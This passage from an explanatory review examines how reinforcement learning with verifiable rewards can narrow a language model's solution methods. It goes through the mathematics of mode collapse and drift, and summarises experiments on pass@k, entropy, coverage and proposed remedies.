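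A community can also go wrong while new evidence keeps arriving, if its members share only their conclusions. Zollman illustrates this with a bag of red and blue marbles. People take turns to draw three marbles in private and then announce which colour they think is in the majority. The first three people all say "red". The fourth draws two blue marbles and one red. She knows that the first person must have drawn at least two reds, which cancels out her own draw, and the second announcement makes red more likely. She says "red", and so does everyone after her, whatever they draw. Economists call this an information cascade. Each person reasons sensibly, but the group never learns what the later people drew, so it can settle on the wrong colour even when all the draws together favour the right one. Laboratory groups largely behave as the theory predicts, although some participants trust their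 own draw over the announcements, which gives later participants new information.

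## Whether a model in training behaves like such a community

A training program, like the researchers in the bandit model, learns only about what it tries. Premise 2 is based on this similarity, and the parts of the two correspond roughly as follows.

| Scientific community | Model in training |
|---|---|
| A researcher runs a trial | The program samples a response |
| The spread of opinion among researchers | The policy |
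| The result of an experiment | The verifier's mark |
| Researchers revise their credences | The update changes the parameters |
| Everyone sees everyone's results | Every response changes the same parameters |
| Nobody uses method B any more | A response is too rare to turn up in the samples |

Since every response changes the same parameters, a model resembles Zollman's complete network, whose researchers agreed soonest and were most often wrong. But those researchers stop using B once they think it slightly worse than A, whereas a model that gives a response a probability of 0.3 still produces it three times in ten. The analogy therefore depends on whether training pushes that probability towards zero even when the response is right.

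### Why the commoner of two right responses gains

To study this on a single problem, theorists give each possible response i its own adjustable number zᵢ, called a logit. The softmax formula turns the logits into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

The average reward is R = Σ pᵢrᵢ, where rᵢ is the reward for response i. Raising zᵢ a little makes response i more probable at the expense of all the others, and the effect on the average reward is

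∂R/∂zᵢ = pᵢ(rᵢ − R).

Ordinary gradient training changes each logit in proportion to this quantity. A response gains more if it is better than average, but also if it is already common, because the program samples common responses more often and credits them each time. Now take two right responses, each with a reward of 1. The log of their ratio, log(p₁/p₂), equals z₁ − z₂, so it grows at the rate

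p₁(1 − R) − p₂(1 − R) = (p₁ − p₂)(1 − R).

With rewards of 0 and 1, R is the probability of a right response. As long as the model makes some mistakes, the more common right response increases its lead over the rarer one, even though the verifier gives both the same reward. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) derives the general form of this equation. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) reaches an equivalent result for group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which scores each response against the rest of its group.

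Suppose a model has only three responses to the divisor problem. It factorises with probability 0.20, lists the divisors with probability 0.10, and gives one particular wrong answer with probability 0.70. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) prove that the more common of two equally rewarded options always gains. They also find that the difference between the two options' values of exp(−z), where z is an option's logit, stays fixed during training. The sum of all the logits stays fixed too, so we can calculate the whole path the probabilities follow.

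| Share of right responses | Factorising | Listing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% (start) | 0.20 | 0.10 | 2 to 1 |
| 90% | 0.75 | 0.15 | 5 to 1 |
| 99% | 0.92 | 0.07 | 14 to 1 |
| 99.9% | 0.98 | 0.02 | 43 to 1 |

Listing, the minority method, becomes more common at first because both right methods gain probability from the wrong answer. It declines only later, when few mistakes are left to remove. A test halfway through training could therefore show that listing had become more common than before.

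Sinha and colleagues call the collapse onto one outcome inevitable. In this idealised setting the ratio does grow without limit, but very slowly, because each tenfold cut in the error rate takes about ten times as much training. Lochab and colleagues show that training leaves a policy unchanged if all its responses are correct, whether it always factorises or splits its responses evenly between the two methods. The objective does not favour either method, so the final mixture depends on the course of training.

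The derivation also depends on what counts as one response. A language model can write out the factorising method in many ways. If each wording had its own logit, the most common wording would gain fastest, so a method that is always worded the same way could overtake a more popular method with many wordings. Lochab and colleagues avoid this by treating all solutions with the same underlying strategy as one response. This is reasonable if a model learns each strategy as a unit, which the derivation assumes without proof.

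In an experiment by Sinha and colleagues, the number of routes to an answer had the opposite effect. They trained a policy to move across a grid to either of two goals with the same reward, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. The policy found both goals early in training, but by the end it went to the goal with 35 paths nearly every time, even though the program included a bonus for varied behaviour. The policy chose one step at a time, so paths to the same goal shared many steps and reinforced each other. A hypothesis that a model can reach by many lines of reasoning might have a similar advantage over one that needs a particular insight.

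### When chance decides instead

The push towards the commoner response depends on how the training program measures the size of a step. An ordinary gradient step measures it by the change in the logits. A *natural* gradient step measures it by the change in the probabilities themselves, and then each probability changes at the rate

dpᵢ/dt = pᵢ(rᵢ − R).

Biologists call this the replicator equation, which describes how types spread in a population according to their fitness. Two correct responses now grow by the same percentage, so their ratio never changes. The model in the example would end up factorising two-thirds of the time and listing the other third.

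Theorists disagree about which description fits GRPO. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) concludes that GRPO keeps the ratio between right responses roughly constant, unlike STaR, a method that fine-tunes a model on its own successful responses and ends with one response taking all the probability. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) also derives replicator dynamics for the responses within a strategy, with random noise added. But Lochab and colleagues derive a steady push towards the more common response. The results differ because the analyses model differently how a change in parameters changes the probabilities. A real language model matches neither account exactly, since its responses to all problems share the same parameters, so a mathematical analysis of one problem can't settle which account is closer.

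Even when training does not consistently favour the more common method, the rarer one can disappear by chance. Suppose factorising and listing are equally common, and a group of eight responses contains three right ones by factorising, one right one by listing and four wrong ones. The update favours factorising, so the next group is slightly more likely to contain it, and nothing restores the balance. Lochab and colleagues tested this with a simulated policy that had three right responses, all equally probable at the start. GRPO concentrated the policy on whichever response got ahead by chance.

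*Rate or Fate?* (2026) compares this noise to genetic drift, in which a gene variant that is neither helpful nor harmful spreads or dies out by chance in a small population. The fluctuations shrink with the square root of the group size, so quadrupling the group size halves them. Drift has no preferred direction, so the average over many training runs stays near the starting mixture. If listing makes up a third of the right responses and drift continues until one method has taken over, listing should win in about a third of the runs and vanish in the rest. Drift may not get that far, because it slows as the model improves and more groups contain only right responses, which produce no update.

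Lochab and colleagues also compare training to a Pólya urn, in which someone draws a coloured ball, puts it back, and adds another of the same colour. Early luck has a lasting influence on the urn, as it does on a policy. But the classic urn settles on a random mixture rather than a single colour, because each new ball matters less as the urn fills. Updates to a policy don't lose influence in this way unless developers reduce the step size.

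### What a small group misses

A response with probability 0.01 is absent from a group of eight with probability 0.99⁸, or 92%. Groups whose rewards are all equal change nothing, so the harm comes from those that change the policy without containing the rare response. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, work out their probability as

(1 − τ)ᴺ − (μ − τ)ᴺ − (1 − μ)ᴺ,

where N is the group size, μ is the probability of any right response and τ is the probability of the rare right response. The table gives the result for μ = 0.5 and τ = 0.01.

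| Group size | Rare response absent | Absent, and the policy changes anyway |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98% | 49% |
| 8 | 92% | 92% |
| 32 | 72% | 72% |
| 128 | 28% | 28% |

Medium-sized groups are the worst for the rare response, because the model often learns nothing from very small groups, and very large groups usually include the rare response. The developers described earlier use group sizes that cover most of this range.

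A right response this rare can still gain probability, although Lochab and colleagues argue that it can only lose it and cannot recover. One group in thirteen includes the response, and the update from that group makes it much more probable. The response can also gain when it is absent from the group. If the update mainly makes one very common wrong answer less probable, the lost probability is spread over all the other responses. The rare response loses probability later, when most of the sampled responses are right and making them more probable makes everything else less so.

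Plyusov and colleagues simulated this with 128,000 possible responses, of which 10,000 were correct. The total probability of a correct response rose at every group size. But at intermediate sizes, training concentrated that probability on a small subset of the 10,000, while training with a group size of 131,072 preserved nearly all of them. They warn that the exact group sizes at which the behavior changes depend on the starting policy, so the simulation doesn't identify a safe group size for a language model. In a language model, training on one problem can also revive a method that didn't appear in the samples for another.

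### What a penalty for leaving the base model preserves

Many training programs subtract a penalty when the policy moves away from the model it started from. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(π(y)/π_base(y)) over the responses y that the new policy produces. The program then maximises

average reward − (1/β) × KL divergence,

where a larger β means a weaker penalty. At the best possible policy, moving a little probability from one response to another must leave this total unchanged. It follows that r(y) − (1/β) log(π(y)/π_base(y)) has the same value for every response. Solving for π(y) gives

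π(y) = π_base(y) × exp(β r(y)) / Z,

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. For two responses, the ratio after training equals the ratio before training multiplied by exp(β(r₁ − r₂)).

If two responses earn the same reward, the second factor is 1 and the ratio between them stays at its base value, however weak the penalty. But even a small difference in reward can change the ratio greatly. With β = 50, a difference of 0.1 multiplies it by e⁵, so two responses that started out equally common end up at about 148 to 1. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) points out that a slight majority among the people who judge a model's responses can produce this kind of gap. If the reward were the share of judges who preferred a response, a 55 to 45 split would give a difference of 0.1.

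The same arithmetic applies to the patient with the cough. If the training data contain many patients with the same record, and the verifier marks each case correctly, the fair probabilities of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30 are also the average rewards for the three diagnoses. A model that starts by giving the diagnoses in those proportions and is trained to the optimum at β = 50 answers "tuberculosis" 99% of the time. The higher average reward for the most likely diagnosis is enough to cause this, without bad luck or feedback from early success. This is a more direct threat to a minority hypothesis than drift, because it arises wherever the evidence leaves a question open but the answer key accepts only one answer. It affects which diagnosis the model offers, but not necessarily the probabilities it states.

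GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) use the formula in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* to argue that the objective often has a single mode (one favoured response or cluster of responses) by design. Better search or more computing power would then not restore the other responses, because the objective itself would favour the single mode. They give two conditions under which this happens. The first is a weak penalty with unequal rewards. At a penalty weight of 0.001 (β = 1,000), they calculate that a reward difference of 0.1 multiplies the ratio by more than 10⁴³. The second is equal rewards with very unequal starting probabilities, in which case no choice of β helps the rare response catch up.

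With equal rewards, though, the single mode was there before RLVR began. GX-Chen and colleagues call a policy multimodal only if all its high-reward responses have a high probability, so a model that starts with a 95 to 5 split and keeps it is not multimodal by their definition, even though it has lost no variety. The formula preserves the mixture at the start of RLVR, which earlier training may already have narrowed. *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* (Dang, Baek and colleagues, 2025) attributes an early loss of variety to supervised fine-tuning.

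*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same formula, that the penalty prevents collapse because every response keeps a probability above zero. The probabilities do stay above zero, but a response with a probability of 10⁻⁴³ will in practice never turn up in a sample. The formula does weaken the claim by Sinha and colleagues that collapse is inevitable even with such penalties, because their equation assumes the program maximises reward alone, and a penalty changes the objective.

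An experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues tests whether training reaches this optimum. They asked a three-billion-parameter language model to pick 1 or 2 at random, and rewarded both answers equally. Across several penalty strengths and random seeds, all but one of the runs produced a model that gave only one of the numbers. Most settled on 1, which the base model favoured. The formula predicts an unchanged ratio, so unless the base model already gave 1 almost exclusively, training went well past the optimum. A steady push towards the more common answer does not easily explain the runs that settled on 2, which suggest that chance played a part. When the researchers raised the reward for the less probable of the correct answers, many runs produced both numbers about equally often.

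### An exact verifier does not mislead

So far the losses have mostly been among right responses. A scientific community can also settle on a false theory, which is more serious, but here the analogy with a model in training largely fails. In the bandit model, a few unlucky trials can make a researcher give up the better method. An exact verifier produces no such unlucky results, because it always marks the right answer right.

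Suppose a model gives the wrong answer to a problem with probability 0.99 and the right one with probability 0.01. In 92% of groups of eight, all the responses are wrong, so the right answer loses no probability. The remaining groups usually contain one right response, with an advantage of +0.875, and seven wrong ones, each with an advantage of −0.125. The right answer therefore gains probability whenever it appears. Zollman's researchers could stay with method A because it succeeds half the time. An exact verifier never rewards a wrong answer, so nothing comparable keeps the model giving it.

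With exact checking, training can leave a false answer in place only if the model never samples the true one. If the right answer has a probability of one in 100,000, it appears in about one in every 12,500 groups of eight samples, and few training programs repeat a problem that often. This case closely resembles the community's untested theory, except that the community gave up on the theory after bad results, whereas the model never tried the right answer.

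The check itself can also cause a lasting error, in two ways. First, the answer key can be wrong. If it lists 22 as the number of divisors of 360, training makes the right answer less likely each time the model gives it. More sampling does not help, just as more biopsies would not have helped Palmer. Second, the reward can be a proxy, which usually tracks what the developers want but is not the same thing. A language model's grade for an essay is an obvious proxy. Even a correct final answer is a proxy if the developers care about sound reasoning, because the verifier gives full marks to faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right answer.

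A verifier is also exact only about the questions it covers. Barzdukas and colleagues built an artificial example with multiple-choice questions labelled A or B. They fine-tuned a small model to imitate two characters in equal measure. "Alice" answers questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, and "Bob" does the reverse. They then used reinforcement learning on questions labelled A only. Accuracy on these rose from 40% to 63%, while accuracy on the same questions labelled B fell from 40% to zero. Every reward was correct, but the model still lost an ability it needed for the questions labelled B. Ordinary models don't contain such neatly divided characters, so the experiment shows that this can happen but not how often.

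### When apparent success is only a proxy

A simulation by Louis and Dubova (2026), in *Nothing Deceives Like Success*, comes closer to proxy rewards than the bandit model does, because its scientists can judge theories only by the data they have collected. Each simulated world has three to eight variables, which are related to each other in some regions and random elsewhere. Between 20 and 200 scientists run a total of 2,500 experiments over 300 rounds. Each scientist's theory is a small neural network fitted to the results. Scientists whose theories perform poorly copy parts of other scientists' networks, and a setting called success bias determines how strongly they favour the networks that appear to perform best.

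Louis and Dubova ran 2,301 simulations with randomly chosen settings. They compared how well each simulated scientist's theory fit the data that scientist had gathered (its perceived success) with how well it fit 1,000 fresh points from the simulated world (its actual success). Scientists overestimated their theories even when they learned nothing from each other, and much more so in worlds with more variables. Strong success bias also widened the gap between perceived and actual success.

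Success bias raised average perceived success (r = 0.17, where 1 is a perfect correlation) but had almost no effect on average actual success (r = −0.05). Within that average, the worst quarter of theories improved as the bias increased (r = 0.36), but the best quarter got worse (r = −0.57). Theories within a community also became more alike. The typical distance between their predictions was 5.5 in the quarter of simulations with the strongest bias and 20.7 in the quarter with the weakest.

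Misjudgment does not fully explain the damage to the best theories. Some communities with strong success bias recognised quality well, in that their most influential members really did have better theories. Even in those communities, the best quarter of theories had a median error of 87.5, compared with 67.7 in communities without the bias. Copying removed bad theories efficiently, but it also removed the variety from which better ones might have come. If this carries over to RLVR, an exact verifier would protect a model from being misled but could still leave it with fewer starting points for new ideas.

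In another experiment, Louis and Dubova had a computer search for the social settings that produced the greatest perceived success. It chose strong success bias and the largest networks allowed, which can memorise random noise. Communities with these settings ranked at the 81st percentile for perceived success but only the 32nd for actual success (95% interval: 15th to 43rd). Developers who choose a training recipe by its score on an imperfect test similarly risk choosing one that performs worse than its score suggests.

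The simulation is still quite different from a language model. Its scientists decide where to collect data, and many keep returning to regions where their theories already do well, whereas in RLVR developers choose the problems. Each scientist holds one theory at a time, and all the scientists in a run have the same success bias. Louis and Dubova accept that their results depend on the kind of world they simulated and may not apply much to real science. They also measure perceived error in absolute terms and actual error in percentages, so the size of the gap between the two is hard to interpret. The finding about the best theories is firmer because it uses only actual error.

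### What only experiments can settle

The mathematics makes the mechanism in premise 2 plausible for right responses, since some can displace others through early success or luck. It gives much less support to the idea that a model will settle on a wrong answer as a community does, unless the check is faulty or the right answer is extremely rare. Where the evidence leaves several answers open, a model can narrow to one because that earns the most reward, even without the mistakes that lead a community to do so.

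Developers could tell these causes apart by training the same model several times with different random seeds, group sizes and penalty strengths. A steady push toward one method would make that method win nearly every time. Drift would make the winner vary from run to run, and larger groups would preserve more of the mixture of methods. If unequal rewards were responsible, changing the seed or group size would have little effect, but strengthening the penalty would have a large one.

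These calculations can't establish the size of the effect in a real model, because they treat one problem at a time and give each response its own logit. In a real model, training on thousands of problems changes the same parameters, which could either spread a habit of giving one answer or preserve rare methods. The calculations also don't show whether a model that settles on one way to count divisors would consider fewer diagnoses for a patient with a cough.

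## Solution methods on problems with checkable answers

Most experiments on premise 2 use mathematics and programming, because researchers can sample hundreds of answers to each problem and automatically count the correct ones. Researchers often find that training raises a model's average success but lowers the share of problems it can solve at least once in many attempts. Both can happen because the two measures are sensitive to different problems.

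Suppose a test has two problems. Before training, a model solves problem A in 30% of attempts and problem B in 2%. Training changes these rates to 90% and 0.1%.

| | Problem A | Problem B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 before | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| pass@1 after | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.45 |
| pass@256 before | 1.00 | 0.994 | 0.997 |
| pass@256 after | 1.00 | 0.23 | 0.61 |

The improvement on A cannot raise pass@256, because 256 attempts were already certain to include a correct answer. The decline on B barely lowers pass@1, since it removes only two successes per hundred attempts, but it leaves most batches of 256 attempts without a correct answer to B.

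A model's pass@256, the share of problems it solves at least once in 256 attempts, can fall without the model losing alternative methods, because a problem may have only one. Plyusov and colleagues trained models on mazes with one accepted path each, and pass@k still dropped during training. The models had no alternative correct paths to lose, so the drop meant that they could no longer solve some of the mazes.

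### Base models overtake trained ones

The best-known comparison is by Yue and colleagues, in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. In their main tests, they compared base models with versions of the same models that other researchers had trained by GRPO. The base models were Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. These tests used six mathematics benchmarks, from school word problems to AIME, and the team ran similar tests on programming and on questions about images.

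The trained models did better than the base models with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them on every mathematics benchmark when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of university-level questions in mathematics and science, the largest base model solved about 9% more of the problems in 128 attempts than its trained version did. One trained model was nearly 30% ahead of its base model with one attempt but fell behind with more attempts.

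A model with hundreds of attempts might reach a correct number through faulty reasoning. Yue and colleagues therefore read the working behind the correct answers to the hardest school problems, which the models solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. The base model had solved 25 of these problems, with sound reasoning at least once on 24. The trained model had also solved 25, with sound reasoning at least once on 23. Lucky guesses are even less likely to explain the programming results, because a program has to pass a whole set of tests.

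Yue and colleagues also found that the base models could plausibly have written the trained models' solutions. They concluded that the RLVR methods of the time made existing abilities more reliable without adding new ones. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's answers, could add new ones. But average pass@k can fall even if a model learns to solve some new problems, as long as it loses the ability to solve more. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) reports that training added successes on selected tasks, but that losses exceeded gains overall for every model tested, from 1 to 14 billion parameters.

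Base models do not always overtake their trained versions when both get many attempts. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), training Qwen3-4B with GRPO raised its average pass@128 on four mathematics competitions from 50.2% to 53.4%. The K2 Team's model for office work also improved at 32 attempts. These exceptions may partly reflect the number of attempts tested, because a base model can need more attempts to catch up on harder problems.

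### Too much training on solved problems

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, attribute the losses to training on problems that the model can already solve. Suppose one of eight sampled responses is correct, and the true success rate is also one in eight. The chance that 256 attempts all fail is then (7/8)²⁵⁶, or about one in 700 trillion. More training on this problem cannot noticeably raise pass@256, but it still concentrates the policy on the responses that happen to be sampled. Chen, Zheng and colleagues call this overtraining, and by their count it accounts for most updates from the first epoch (one pass through the training problems).

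They trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model for 20 epochs on about 7,500 competition problems. The table shows the model's average results on Minerva and on OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad problems.

| | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 26.5% | 79.7% |
| After epoch 5 | 37.3% | 75.2% |
| After epoch 20 | 37.7% | 70.6% |

The last 15 epochs added almost nothing to pass@1 and lowered pass@256 by 4.6 points. Stopping at epoch 5 would have avoided about half of the total drop in pass@256. The other half came while pass@1 was still rising quickly, so training for too long cannot fully explain the drop.

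Chen, Zheng and colleagues then trained versions of the model only on problems where a particular number of its eight responses were correct. Training only on problems with no correct responses raised pass@256 above the base model on both benchmarks. Ordinary GRPO can't learn from these problems because it subtracts the group's average reward, which leaves every response with a reward of zero. Their method instead gave every wrong response a reward of −1 without subtracting the average. This made those wrong responses less likely and all other responses more likely, including correct ones the model had not yet produced.

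This shows that RLVR does not have to lower pass@256, but it is weaker evidence that RLVR teaches a model to solve new problems. When all eight responses to a problem are wrong, the model could often still solve it with more attempts. If pass@256 on a problem is 99%, all eight responses will be wrong 87% of the time.

A more direct test compared a model's results before and after ordinary training. The base model had failed 265 problems in all 256 attempts. After training, the model solved 38 of these at least once, but it failed 152 of the 711 problems that the base model had solved. Of the 38 gains, 21 depended on a single correct response, which a second batch from the base model might also have produced, and only three had five or more correct responses. The losses are harder to attribute to chance, because the base model had solved 32 of the 152 lost problems at least five times each.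 Chen, Zheng and colleagues also think that early training improves scores partly by teaching the model to give answers in the expected format.

Their remedy, Bayesian Boundary Gating, gives more weight to problems on which progress could still raise pass@k. If a problem's success rate is p, a small increase in p raises pass@k in proportion to

k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹.

Because p is unknown, the program represents it with a beta distribution, as Zollman's researchers did. After m correct responses out of n, the tallies are m + 1 successes and n − m + 1 failures. The problem's weight is the average of k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹ over this distribution. With n = 8 and k = 16, the weight is 6.0 for a problem with no correct responses, 2.1 for one, 0.7 for two and 0.2 for three. The program skips problems with four or more correct responses.

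With this method, average pass@256 on the two benchmarks was 79.8%, within a tenth of a point of the base model's. Average pass@1 was 37.1%. On MATH-500, an easier benchmark, pass@1 was 75.6%, compared with 77.5% for GRPO. The method also reduces the reward for correct responses, and this change prevented part of the loss even without the weighting. Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences between methods may not be reliable.

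### What a fall in entropy means

Developers usually monitor a model's entropy during training, because sampling hundreds of answers to every problem is expensive. Cui and colleagues derived in 2025 how an update changes the entropy H of the model's choice of next token:

ΔH ≈ −η Cov(log pₐ, pₐAₐ),

where η is the step size, pₐ is the probability of token a, and Aₐ is its advantage. The covariance is positive when the tokens the model already favours also tend to have high advantages, and entropy then falls. Lowering the probability of tokens that were already unlikely can have the same effect. Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, checked a version of this relation across 44 intervals between saved copies of models in training. It correctly predicted whether entropy would rise or fall in 42 of them.

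A fall in entropy can be harmless, though, because total entropy includes the variety of a model's mistakes. Yu and colleagues separate the parts with an exact formula:

total entropy = entropy of right versus wrong + P(right) × entropy among right responses + P(wrong) × entropy among wrong responses.

Suppose half of a model's responses to the divisor problem are correct, split equally between factorising and listing, and the other half are spread evenly over eight wrong answers. The entropy of its responses is 1 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 3 bits. Entropy falls to 1 bit if training removes every mistake and keeps both methods in equal use, but only to 2.5 bits if training removes the listing method and leaves the mistakes unchanged. A developer who tracked only total entropy would worry more about the first case, although the model loses a method only in the second.

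Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters using six versions of RLVR. The versions that kept more entropy did not consistently score better. One version reduced entropy almost to zero early in training, yet the two models' scores on MATH-500 rose from 49% to 61% and from 36% to 71%. Wrong responses had higher token entropy than right responses to the same questions in all 12 comparisons, and the difference was clear in ten. Much of the entropy that developers try to preserve may therefore be uncertainty in failed attempts.

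The trained models used moderately fewer solution strategies than the base model. Yu and colleagues grouped correct solutions by strategy and calculated an effective number of strategies, which is higher when a model uses them more evenly. The trained models kept between 84% and 99.9% of the base model's effective number. The version with almost no entropy kept the least and had the lowest pass@64. These results come from one epoch of training and one random seed, and another model judged whether the reasoning was valid.

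Methods that protect entropy also have risks. Cui and colleagues proposed Clip-Cov, which restrains the few token updates that reduce entropy most. In the larger model's run with Clip-Cov, accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 training steps. The responses had grown until they hit the length limit, and almost none contained a final answer in the required form.

### The narrowing starts at the first step

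Nobody can list every way to solve an olympiad problem, so these experiments cannot measure coverage directly. In *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, Zhou and Li (2026) used a number puzzle called Countdown, for which a program can list every solution. The player combines three or four numbers to reach a target. For example, 4, 5, 7 and 9 can make 24 as 4 × 7 + 5 − 9 or as 4 × 9 − 5 − 7. Zhou and Li trained Qwen2.5-3B with PPO, an older algorithm related to GRPO, and sampled 320 responses to each of 150 new puzzles.

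| | pass@1 | pass@256 | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.001 | 0.228 | 0.097 |
| Step 50 | 0.051 | 0.596 | 0.337 |
| Step 275 | 0.285 | 0.385 | 0.111 |

Coverage fell by two-thirds after step 50, but not below the base model's level. The base model gave fewer than 3% of its responses in the required format, so early training revealed many solutions that later training suppressed. In a publicly available GRPO run, coverage also fell later in training, from 0.467 to 0.268, while pass@1 more than tripled. Only part of the PPO model's decline came from puzzles it could no longer solve. On the 58 puzzles it solved at both step 50 and step 275, coverage fell from 0.56 to 0.29.

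Zhou and Li then measured how training had changed the model's probability of generating correct solutions written by their puzzle-solving program. Between steps 25 and 275, tokens up to the first arithmetic operator became about 90 times less likely on average, while later tokens became only about 1.3 times less likely. The model now rarely started these solutions, which raised the question of whether it could still finish them.

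To test whether the model could still complete solutions that it no longer started, researchers took 28 openings that it had used at step 50 but never used in 320 samples at step 275. When they supplied the opening, with a phrase such as "Let me try: 4 *", the step-275 model reached a correct solution 53% of the time, compared with 48% for the step-50 model. The uncertainty in these figures means that a small loss of ability is possible, but the step-275 model could still complete many of these solutions.

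Asking for a different method raised coverage only from 0.111 to 0.125. The model no longer offered most of these solutions and rarely produced them on request, but it could often finish one that someone else had started. In contrast, the medical model that Puri and colleagues trained readily listed three diagnoses when asked. Blending the later model's upper layers with their step-50 versions worked better than prompting, raising coverage to 0.152 with no measurable loss of accuracy.

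The same narrowing appears in ordinary mathematics. One school problem says how many cookies a baker has left and asks how many he baked the year before. Qwen2.5-7B worked backwards from the final number in 10 of its 59 correct responses. After RLVR, it did so in none of 64, and 53 responses set up the same equation instead. On six mathematics benchmarks, the entropy of the first calculation fell by 30% for this model and by 41% for a version twice the size. Pass@64 was almost unchanged for both, so their methods became less varied without reducing the number of problems they could solve. The maze models, by contrast, had no alternative methods to lose but became unable to solve some problems.

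The narrowing can begin with the first word of a response, before any calculation. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) found that training makes the most common first word even more common, although the choice of first word has little to do with whether the answer is correct. This narrowing is therefore hard to explain as the removal of mistakes.

Learning to solve Countdown does not require this much narrowing. Zhou and Li also fine-tuned a model on example solutions, and it reached 0.709 coverage and 0.333 pass@1. The GRPO model had a higher pass@1, 0.429, but much lower coverage, 0.268. Fine-tuning on more solutions per puzzle increased coverage further. Karouzos and colleagues compared the stages of Olmo 3 and found that earlier training also affects how much RLVR narrows a model.

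### Remedies and what they reward

Several methods try to keep the accuracy gains of RLVR without the narrowing. F-GRPO, by Plyusov and colleagues, multiplies the advantages in a group of responses by (1 − s)^γ, where s is the share of correct responses. With γ = 0.5, a group with one correct response out of eight keeps 94% of its influence, and a group with seven keeps 35%. The aim is to protect rare correct answers, but the protection is only indirect because a rare solution method and a common one still receive equal credit within a group.

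Much of F-GRPO's benefit may come from smaller updates. F-GRPO raised average pass@256 on mathematics from GRPO's 64.1% to 70.3%, but GRPO reached 69.2% when its learning rate was lowered by a matching amount. F-GRPO's weighting had a clearer advantage on tests outside mathematics, with 63.3% against 57.9%. Penalising departures from the starting model raised the mathematics figure to 72.0%, slightly above the base model's 70.5%.

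Plyusov and colleagues also varied the group size in ordinary GRPO. Pass@256 was 75.0% with groups of two, 64.1% with groups of eight and 70.1% with groups of 32. Medium-sized groups did worst, as their formula for missed rare responses had suggested.

Li, Zhang and colleagues' method, Darling, rewards variety directly. It uses a classifier to judge which responses to a problem are essentially the same, then multiplies each response's reward for correctness by a score for how much the response differs from the others. If two of four correct solutions share a method and the other two each use their own, the two that share a method get difference scores of 2/3 and the others get 1. Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B scored higher with Darling than with GRPO, both with one attempt per problem and with 128.

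The classifier has to recognise differences in meaning. When Li, Zhang and colleagues rewarded unusual word sequences instead, the model sometimes switched languages or commented on how hard the problem was, and its pass@1 fell below GRPO's. They also tried Darling on open-ended requests, using a model of human preferences in place of a verifier. In an 8-billion-parameter model, GRPO reduced the average number of distinct responses per request from 5.3 to 2.1, whereas with Darling it was 5.5. So this kind of narrowing can occur without checkable answers.

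Evolution strategies change how the program searches and do not reward variety. The program makes many copies of the model with small random changes to their parameters, scores each copy, and moves the model towards the changes that did well. Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, compared this with GRPO on three models trained on school mathematics. GRPO ended below the starting model at both 16 and 32 attempts in 15 of 18 comparisons. Evolution strategies had higher averages than GRPO at both, but smaller gains at one attempt, and in the largest model their average pass@1 fell from 60.1% to 59.6%. Ba and colleagues gave both methods the same amount of computation, so evolution strategies may have done better at 16 and 32 attempts partly because the models learned less.

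Adaptive replay stores correct solutions that a model produced before RLVR. In *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay*, Li, Galhotra and Cardie (2026) sampled 128 responses to each training problem from the starting model and kept up to three distinct correct ones. During RLVR, the method trains the model on a stored solution only if the model has become less likely to produce it than at the start.

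Li, Galhotra and Cardie decided to store solutions because of a simulation with two equally rewarded methods. In 832 of 900 runs, one method became so rare that it appeared less than once per group on average. It recovered within the next 200 updates in only 2.6% of those runs. Replaying stored solutions largely prevented such losses in real models, where at most 4% of the correct solutions tested became ten or more times less likely. The models' equations still became less varied than they were at the start, but the drop was smaller than under GRPO. Replay can preserve only solutions that the starting model already produces, and the researchers tested it only on models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters.

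The table shows one model for each remedy, with average scores in the order starting model, ordinary RLVR, remedy.

| Remedy | Model | pass@1 (%) | pass@k (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary gating | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 26.5, 37.7, 37.1 | k = 256: 79.7, 70.6, 79.8 |
| F-GRPO | Qwen2.5-7B | 10.9, 37.3, 38.6 | k = 256: 70.5, 64.1, 70.3 |
| Darling | Qwen3-4B | 14.3, 23.4, 26.9 | k = 128: 50.2, 53.4, 61.0 |
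| Evolution strategies | Llama-3.2-3B | 44.1, 47.1, 45.9 | k = 32: 78.6, 77.0, 80.4 |
| Adaptive replay | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 36.7, 37.9, 41.2 | k = 8: 59.9, 60.2, 61.1 |

The rows cannot be used to rank the remedies because their tests and numbers of attempts differ. They show that a model can gain accuracy without losing pass@k, so the losses result from particular training choices. This supports a weaker form of premise 2, that RLVR often narrows the range of methods a model uses but does not have to.

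### Different routes to the same answer

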